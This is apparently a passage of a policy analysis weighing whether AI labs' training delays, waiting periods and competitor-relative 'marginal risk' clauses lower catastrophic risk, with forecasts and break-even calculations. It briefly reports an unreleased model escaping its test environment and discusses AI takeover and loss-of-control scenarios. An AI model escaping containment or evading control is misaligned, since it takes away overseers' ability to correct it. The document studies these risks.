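In the third stage, AI improves itself. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company has limited computing power for experiments. The pace depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last. If not, progress slows until the company gets more chips.

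The forecasters run the model many times with different input values and report the median. They say only some of the values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he says the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

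OpenAI had already stopped its own frontier training in August because an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic may therefore have lost less ground by waiting than it would have against a rival training at full speed.

In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another sees more than a delay in Amodei's essay, writing that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Without Anthropic's earlier training schedule, outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks is a real delay.

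Separately, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, which Amodei calls an experiment. He wants the law to make all frontier companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a government agency extend the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too.

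### What the simulations found

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for all three measures. The estimates refer to the superhuman AI researcher and to a later milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Who would follow it | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Anthropic | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
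| A 14-day wait for each new model, kept up throughout | Anthropic | About 2 weeks for the AI researcher and 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| A 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | All frontier companies | About 2 months for the AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms and running experiments, partly on chips that the training run would have used. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the American companies are. He is describing Anthropic's setback relative to its rivals, which can be large even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only days.

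A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. That gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers far too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation model as before and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

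Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that companies would apply it to every small improvement in a model. He describes the figures as medians of wide distributions. The AI Futures Project favours an immediate pause in AI research, so it has some reason to stress how little the voluntary measures achieve, but anyone can change the inputs and rerun the model.

### One lab's delay and the world's delay

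Delaying the leading lab in a simulation does not always delay AI progress worldwide. Lifland links to an example run whose settings include a "Leading lab" in the United States and a Chinese one. If the estimates for Anthropic's own measures use the same structure, they estimate the effect of slowing the American leader when no second American company is close behind to take its place.

In reality, a lab that slows down alone can delay dangerous AI only by as much as its lead. Suppose the leader is two weeks ahead and slows by four weeks. Its rival then builds dangerous AI first, two weeks later than the leader would have. A slowdown by the second-place lab has no direct effect on the date. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. The four weeks in the table are therefore close to the longest delay that Anthropic's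 14-day wait could cause, unless rivals who use its models or copy its methods slow down too.

If every American company had to wait, this limit would not apply, but Chinese developers could still catch up. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within a lead of that size, though a 5-month delay would use up most of a 6-month lead.

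### How far to trust the model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than its previous model had. In November 2026, after new evidence about Anthropic, the forecasters moved their dates much earlier.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for about eleven weeks. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic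 said it removed the evidence to avoid speeding up other developers.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given that less than a 4% chance. The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

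The results also depend on assumptions that nobody can yet test. ronbodkin's variant of the model distinguishes between research taste that AI can learn from quick feedback and the harder skill of judging whether a result has real value. In this variant, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in June 2027 if the second skill improves as fast as the first, and in February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast. That 20-month difference is several times larger than any delay in the table. But each delay is the difference between two runs with the same assumptions, so it may be more reliable than either date.

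### Why a pause differs from an absence

Sixty months would fit about 43 six-week pauses. If each caused 2 to 3 days of delay, the total would be 2.9 to 4.3 months, a range that includes the 3.2 months estimated by counting research input. The match is a coincidence, because the two calculations describe different events.

In the pause, Anthropic keeps its staff, chips and customers, and most of its research continues. If a lab with a quarter of the field's input stopped all its research for six weeks and nobody filled in, progress would slow by 13% at a λ of 0.5, a delay of 5 to 6 days. If the lab had never existed, the field would have gone without all of its research for years, but others would have had those years to hire the staff, buy the chips and serve the customers that the lab would have had.

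A lab can also recover lost time after a pause. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies keep finding better algorithms while a limit on training is in force. When the limit ends, they can use these all at once and get close to the original trend again. A lab that never existed can't catch up this way because it has no accumulated improvements to use.

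Copying has the opposite effect. During a pause of some weeks, rivals can still learn from the models and ideas a lab has already released. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. As in the oil comparison, a lab that rivals copy contributes more than its own share of research, so s in the formula should be higher.

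A lab that pauses can also influence its rivals, which it couldn't do if it didn't exist. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which a lab stops training, moves people to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. If rivals did follow, the delay could be far longer than the one in the table, so the modest delay shown there doesn't settle whether a pause is worthwhile. The longer delay depends on the lab being important enough for its rivals to care.

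### When AI does much of the research

Automating AI research changes how long an early delay lasts. Suppose that without a certain lab, the field would have been one month behind in 2023, and that progress later doubles in speed. If the doubling comes entirely from outside causes, such as more chips, the field without the lab needs only half a month to make up the lost progress. But if it comes entirely from AI helping to build better AI, the field without the lab also gets that help a month late, so it stays a month behind.

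Anthropic's recent acceleration is closer to the second case. If AI accounts for a factor of 1.7 in a twofold speed-up, other causes account for a factor of about 1.2, and a one-month delay from before the speed-up would still be about 25 days afterwards. This assumes that the rest of the field has sped up for the same reasons. If it has, AI is still ahead by most of the months that Anthropic's early work added.

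When progress is twice as fast, a company gains in one month the capability that used to take two, so a delay of the same length holds back twice as much progress. Whether it also removes twice as much risk depends on what people do with the time.

Automated AI research depends more on chips and less on staff, and chips are the easiest part of a lab to replace. That should raise ρ for a lab that closes now. But a better model gets more research done per chip, so a lab that keeps its best model to itself may account for a larger share of the field's progress than of its chips.

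## Turning months of acceleration into a change in risk

The risk a lab adds by speeding up AI depends on both how many months earlier dangerous AI arrives and k, the percentage points of catastrophic risk added by each month of earlier arrival. If a lab brings dangerous AI forward by three months, it adds 0.3 percentage points of risk when k is 0.1 and six points when k is 2.

k is the least certain number in the accounting identity. Extra time reduces risk only if people use it for something that works, such as safety research, laws or better defences, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of this work buys. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the unknown productivity of safety research the centre of a formal model for this reason. Market positions and safety ratings offer at least indirect evidence about p and the safety margin. For k there are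 only judgements, and even its sign is open to dispute, because waiting has dangers of its own.

### Three shapes

The simplest assumption is that each month of acceleration adds the same amount of risk. This may be roughly right for a few months, but it cannot hold over long periods. At 0.5 percentage points a month, 40 months of extra time would eliminate a 20% risk.

The cost could instead shrink as preparation time grows, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. In a common version, each month removes the same share of the risk that is left:

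R(T) = R₀·e^(−cT), so k = c·R(T)

R₀ is the risk with no extra preparation, T is the number of months of preparation, and c is roughly the share of the remaining risk that a month removes. If two years of work halve the risk, c is about 2.9%. A month then removes 0.58 percentage points when the risk is 20%, but only 0.14 points once it has fallen to 5%, so losing a month does the most harm when the world has prepared little.

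Perhaps only the time close to the dangerous stage matters. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers learn far more from current models.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a similar pattern into a model. He assumes moderate safety progress until AGI exists, because researchers don't yet have the system that matters most. Once they have it, progress is very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow. Under these assumed rates, one month could yield many times as much safety progress as another.

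If this is right, a month of acceleration in 2021 and a month now have very different costs. Suppose a lab's early work moves every later date forward by one month. The world enters the dangerous stage a month sooner but spends just as long in it, so it loses only a month of research on weak models. If the lab shortens the dangerous stage itself by a month, it removes some of the most useful time. The acceleration term then needs two parts:

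k_early·m_early + k_late·m_late

If a month of acceleration raises risk by 0.1 points early on (k_early) and by 1 point later (k_late), three early months plus 0.2 late months raise it by 0.5 points. With three late months and 0.2 early months, the increase is about 3 points.

k_early is probably above zero even if early safety research achieved nothing, since legislatures and regulators also need time. Early acceleration can shorten the late stage indirectly too. If it draws in more competitors, the leading lab will have a smaller lead to spend on safety when it matters.

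### Slopes from published judgements

A few people have published estimates of risk for different amounts of time, and the difference between two such estimates gives an average k. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with decreasing political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and the risk of an AI takeover is 7%. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little support. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes an effort, and the risk is 75%.

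Going from 75% to 7% over ten years gives an average of 0.57 percentage points a month. But Plans A and E also differ in how hard people try. Greenblatt's figure of 45% for something like today's world is a better starting point, and it gives an average of 0.32 points a month. Much of the 30-point gap between 75% and 45% seems to come from effort rather than time.

The AI Futures Project gives an example with a larger change in risk per month. Lifland and colleagues imagine 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause, which gives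 a reduction of 2.9 percentage points a month. That probably overstates the effect of time alone, because the policy would also reward companies for withdrawing misaligned models and using safer, more expensive designs.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", but he does not say by how much. The last row of the table assumes he means halving a risk of 20%.

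| Judgement | Fall in risk | Extra time | Average k | Share of remaining risk removed each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan E to Plan A | 75% to 7% | 10 years | 0.57 points | 2.0% |
| Greenblatt, today's effort to Plan A | 45% to 7% | 10 years | 0.32 points | 1.5% |
| AI Futures Project's example, as Gan reads it | 75% to 40% | 1 year | 2.9 points | 5.1% |
| Amodei, if "greatly" means by half | 20% to 10% | 1 to 2 years | 0.4 to 0.8 points | 2.8% to 5.6% |

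The values of k differ by a factor of nine, but the monthly shares differ by a factor of less than four, so much of the disagreement about k is about how high the risk is to begin with. Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and safety research were as productive as in Gan's main scenario, a year's pause would lower the risk to about 4%, a drop of roughly 0.5 percentage points a month.

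All these slopes probably overstate k, because people who imagine a slower world usually also imagine more careful developers, and k should exclude any change in care.

### A year or two, or many years

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei is too optimistic. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

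Amodei also thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Lifland takes him to imply that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees because he thinks the necessary slowdown is far longer than the American lead over China. They could still agree on how much the first months reduce risk. If Gan's formula is extended beyond the one year used to fit it, the risk falls from 75% to 40% after one year, 18% after two and 8% after three. The first year lowers the risk by an average of 2.9 percentage points a month and the third by only 0.8, so someone who thinks many years are necessary can still think the first months help the most.

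Short delays could also achieve almost nothing. If aligning superintelligence takes ten years of work and anything less fails, a world with only two years faces catastrophe whether or not it loses three months. Extreme pessimism about alignment can therefore weaken the case against a lab that speeds things up a little. Critics who hold this view can answer that the lost months still matter because governments need time to agree to stop.

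### Early or late in the dangerous period

Lifland and colleagues would save most of the extra time for late in an intelligence explosion, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* similarly recommends that a leading company with limited time accept some risk of losing control at earlier stages so that it has longer to make the handover of work to AI safe.

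Gan's model suggests the opposite. It separates the danger of keeping a powerful AI model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. A pause prevents new advances but prolongs the danger from the existing model. Knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, so a month of safety work is worth most at the start of the 18 months. With the usual amount of safety research, its value falls below zero just before month 16, because by then the existing model is itself dangerous and new knowledge can prevent little future danger.

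Gan also considers what happens if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end while half of early knowledge stops being useful. A 12-month pause then works best if it starts in month 9, when it lowers risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. Timing therefore matters much less than pausing at all. The most valuable months are those in which models can teach researchers a lot but are not yet very dangerous to run. Amodei evidently thinks that time has come. Gan's model starts only when AI can fully automate coding, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a month in 2021.

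### Arguments that earlier could be safer

Some people think k could be negative, meaning that earlier arrival lowers the risk. One reason is a hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up while AI development is held back. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists this among the factors that could increase AI risk. Once development resumes, developers could use all of that computing power at once and make a sudden jump in capability. Bostrom adds that society would have had no chance to learn from weaker systems.

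In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing from it. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the lab resumes with more chips, passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to each. This result depends on the danger of an advance rising no faster than its speed. If sudden jumps are disproportionately dangerous, the pause could raise the risk instead.

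The overhang argument is a weak defense of a lab's existence. Without the lab, other companies would have used most of its chips, so no large unused stock would have built up. The lab's orders also encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which increases the computing power available later.

More generally, delay may be useless if safety research does not work. In Gan's model, when safety research produces no knowledge, a policy that slows development for a year by limiting research computing power raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. That is a k of about −0.45 points a month. Few people on either side think safety research is worthless, though, and an organisation founded to do it can hardly use this argument.

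Safety research may also need capable models, which was part of Anthropic's original case. Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to speed up early and use some of the time saved for that pause.

The early speed-up in Bostrom's model does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Safety research makes some progress before AGI, so reaching AGI sooner raises the risk for any given length of pause. Speed is beneficial in the model because people are dying of other causes in the meantime, but the net-risk test does not count those deaths. The later pause also has to take place, and Bostrom acknowledges that a leading developer can pause alone only until a competitor catches up. A new lab can help the world reach AGI sooner while leaving the leader less time to pause.

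### Rival states and other dangers

Delay could also let a less careful country build the decisive system. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Carlsmith wrote for himself and not for Anthropic, gives an example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if the first country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival would rush anyway, but raises it by 40 if the rival would have held back. A country that assumes its rival will never hold back may bring about the more dangerous outcome.

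This argument supports a faster lab only if the lab widens its country's lead. If American and Chinese developers copy its methods and all move forward by three months, the lead stays the same and everyone has less time. A lab that keeps its advances secret and secure could widen the lead, but it would also spread fewer of its safety methods.

Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that safe superintelligence might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk when AI risk is high compared with all the others, and to raise it when AI risk is comparatively low. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In that model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the yearly percentage improvement in safety falls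 to the yearly background risk.

Carlsmith puts the background risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. On that estimate, delay reduces total risk if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.008 points a month. A k of 0.5 is sixty times that monthly threshold. He thinks the benefit of delay would easily exceed the threshold for at least a few years. His biggest doubt is that other dangers could grow in the meantime, for example if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build. He also warns against demanding near-certain safety before development resumes, because the benefit of each further month shrinks while the background risk continues.

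### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

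(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This compares an immediate launch with never launching. The choice to wait a little longer has a much stricter condition. Suppose the yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and the risk at launch is P. In Bostrom's model, waiting another month increases life expectancy if it lowers that risk by more than

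[m₀(1 − P) − m₁]/12

With Bostrom's figures, m₀ is 2.5% and m₁ is 0.07%. If P is 20%, the threshold is 0.16 points a month. A k of 0.5 is about three times that, so even someone who cares only about the lifespans of people now alive should prefer a delay at first. His full model adds discounting, quality of life and other factors, which move the threshold. Under most of its settings, the best delay is a few years at most, because safety progress slows until another month of waiting does more harm than good.

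The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Carlsmith considers ignoring future generations a glaring moral omission. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its perspective as correct all things considered, but thought it could be one component of a more complex view.

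Because the net-risk test leaves out lives saved by AI, none of this changes whether a lab passes, only how much failing matters.

### A break-even calculation

How much acceleration a lab's own caution can pay for follows from the identity. Leaving out D and S, the lab breaks even when

m = p(r_C − r_L)/k

Suppose p is 0.25, the replacement's risk is 20% and the lab's is 15%. The safety margin is then five percentage points, which lowers total risk by 0.25 × 5, or 1.25 points. If k is 0.5 points a month, 2.5 months of acceleration would cancel that reduction.

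The rough count of research input gave 3.2 months of acceleration for a lab with a quarter of the field's input and 1.6 months for one with an eighth. At 3.2 months, acceleration adds 1.6 points of risk, so total risk rises by 0.35 points and the lab fails the test. At 1.6 months, it adds only 0.8 points, so total risk falls by 0.45 points and the lab passes. Both results assume that p, the lab's chance of building the decisive system, is 0.25, but the smaller lab's chance would probably be lower. If p also halved, to 0.125, the smaller lab would break even at 1.25 months, so it would fail at 1.6.

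Halving the margin has the same effect as halving p or doubling k. Which input matters most therefore depends on how far its plausible values range:

| Input changed | Range | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 to 4 months |
| Safety margin | 1 to 8 points | 0.5 to 4 months |
| k | 2.9 to 0.1 points a month | 0.4 to 12.5 months |

k moves the result most. The top of its range is the AI Futures Project's example, and the bottom is the value used above for an early month. If k were zero or negative, no amount of acceleration would make the lab fail.

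This table exaggerates the uncertainty in one respect, because the margin and k tend to rise and fall together. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will usually expect both careful development and extra time to prevent more harm. In the example, the lab's system is 25% less risky than its replacement's, and a month of delay removes 2.5% of the risk. The break-even point is 0.25 × 25%/2.5%, or 2.5 months, whether the total risk is 20% or 2%, so two people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on whether the lab passes.

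They would still have to agree on how much of the risk a month removes. Using the published judgements of that share, the break-even point is about four months on Greenblatt's figures, starting from today's level of effort, so the lab that adds 3.2 months passes. On the AI Futures Project's example, the break-even point is 1.2 months, so the lab that adds 1.6 months fails.

The timing of the acceleration can also reverse the results. If the 3.2 months all came early, at 0.1 points each, they would add only 0.32 points of risk and the lab would pass easily. If the 1.6 months came near the dangerous stage, at one point each, they would add 1.6 points and the lab would fail. If Amodei is right that extra time was of little use in 2023 but is very valuable now, Anthropic's early acceleration added little risk, and any acceleration it causes today adds much more.

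## Marginal-risk rules in companies' own policies

A lab deciding whether to release a model can't look up k or its own safety margin, so it follows a written safety policy. Several of these policies now include a form of net-risk reasoning, in which the company may consider how much risk its model adds to what rivals already impose. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found such reasoning in at least six of the thirteen published developer safety frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

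### From Anthropic's own risk to the industry's

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, in 2023, was about absolute risk. The company set capability levels, listed the safeguards needed at each one, and committed to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

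In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. They add that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise to pause was binding, and failed to correct that impression.

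The rewrite of 24 February 2026 turned the exception into the main principle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now explains that catastrophic risk depends on what many developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic writes that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

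This is the replacement argument applied to a pause. Suppose a pause lowers p, the lab's chance of building the decisive system, from 0.25 to 0.15, and the safety margin is four percentage points. Total risk rises by 0.4 points. If each month of delay removes 0.2 points, the pause has to postpone dangerous AI by two months to offset the increase, which one lab can seldom do alone. With a margin of one point, half a month would be enough. Anthropic's scenario also assumes that other labs keep going. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted action on the collective problem.

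Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND describes its highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause.

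Anthropic moved its stronger future safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Its policy used to set a high standard that it could lower if rivals fell short, but now sets a lower standard that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

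### What version 3.4 requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses how dangerous its models are and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

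Extra duties apply if Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. The report must then cover:

- how its current and future models, and their safeguards, compare with competitors'
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
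- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The first item corresponds roughly to the safety margin in the accounting identity, and the last two to S. No item on the list requires an estimate of m (the months by which a new model speeds up the field) or D (how much less careful rivals become in response).

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. A marginal-risk argument could therefore matter enough to require the four analyses but not enough to require this approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy,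 and so may have to decide whether a report they support needs approval from the board and the trust.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

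| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can |
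| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The first commitment would make Anthropic use a clear lead for safety, as its supporters hope a careful leader would. But American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so it may seldom apply. The second applies only when every such competitor is careful. Neither requires any delay in a close race against a less careful lab, the situation in which Anthropic's defenders most want it at the frontier.

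A pause in that situation would be voluntary, like the training delay that Amodei announced in November 2026. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and the policy now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

These rules may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The first commitment covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could already apply if competitors were far enough behind. Anthropic said it was still evaluating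 the implications.

### Whether a Risk Report has relied on marginal risk

Anthropic does not seem to have needed the marginal-risk rule in either its February *Risk Report* (2026) or its August *Risk Report* (2026). The rule applies only when absolute risk across the industry is high, and a company that rates the danger as low can justify going ahead without mentioning its rivals. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after the year's cybersecurity incidents, but still considered the risk of the most serious harms low, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

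According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report does discuss marginal risk. It also acknowledges that Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere, for example because rivals copy its models and methods and its success attracts investment. Anthropic weighs this against benefits such as its safeguards, its publications on risk, its support for safety laws and its delayed release of a powerful model, and concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these claims but points out that the company cannot be objective about them. A cost-benefit test is easier to pass than the net-risk test because it can include benefits that don't reduce risk.

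Outside reviewers have questioned the low ratings. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

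The marginal-risk duties never begin if Anthropic rates the industry's absolute risk too low. The new policy therefore gives the company a reason not to call the risk high, though a much weaker one than the old policy gave it not to declare a threshold crossed.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Williams and colleagues quote the clauses that let three leading labs adjust their safeguards when others are less careful. The clauses were in force in October 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

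| Framework | When the company may relax its safeguards | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share evidence of this |
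| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | None |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest on paper. If every lab could relax its safeguards only while staying more protective than the lab it cited as justification, the least careful lab could never relax, because it would have no one to cite. Standards could fall only if some developer ignored the rule. The others could then lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

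Google DeepMind's clause is narrower because it concerns protection against theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is easier to get elsewhere. An earlier version, from February 2025, went further by making the company's adoption of its own protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that line in September but still wrote that some precautions benefit society much less unless the whole industry takes them.

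Meta's February 2025 framework includes a marginal-risk comparison in its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this definition.

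### How the comparison can become circular

Two labs can each use the other to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose both labs' models could help someone make a biological weapon. With strict safeguards on both models, the risk of an attack is 2%. If either lab removes its safeguards, attackers will use that lab's model, and the risk rises to 10%. Once lab A has removed its safeguards, lab B adds no risk by removing its own. Lab A can then say restoring its safeguards wouldn't lower the risk, because attackers would switch to lab B's model. Both labs are right about their marginal risk, but the risk would return to 2% if they both restored their safeguards.

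This could start with lab B wrongly believing that lab A has dropped its safeguards. B would then drop its own, which would give A a real reason to follow. Williams and colleagues think such mistakes are likely, since labs keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do. Judging a rival's model is also harder than judging one's own, and in May 2025 Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, though it applied them anyway.

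The claim that lab B adds no risk also assumes that attackers know which model is unprotected, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. The claim is even less plausible for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second one like it nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

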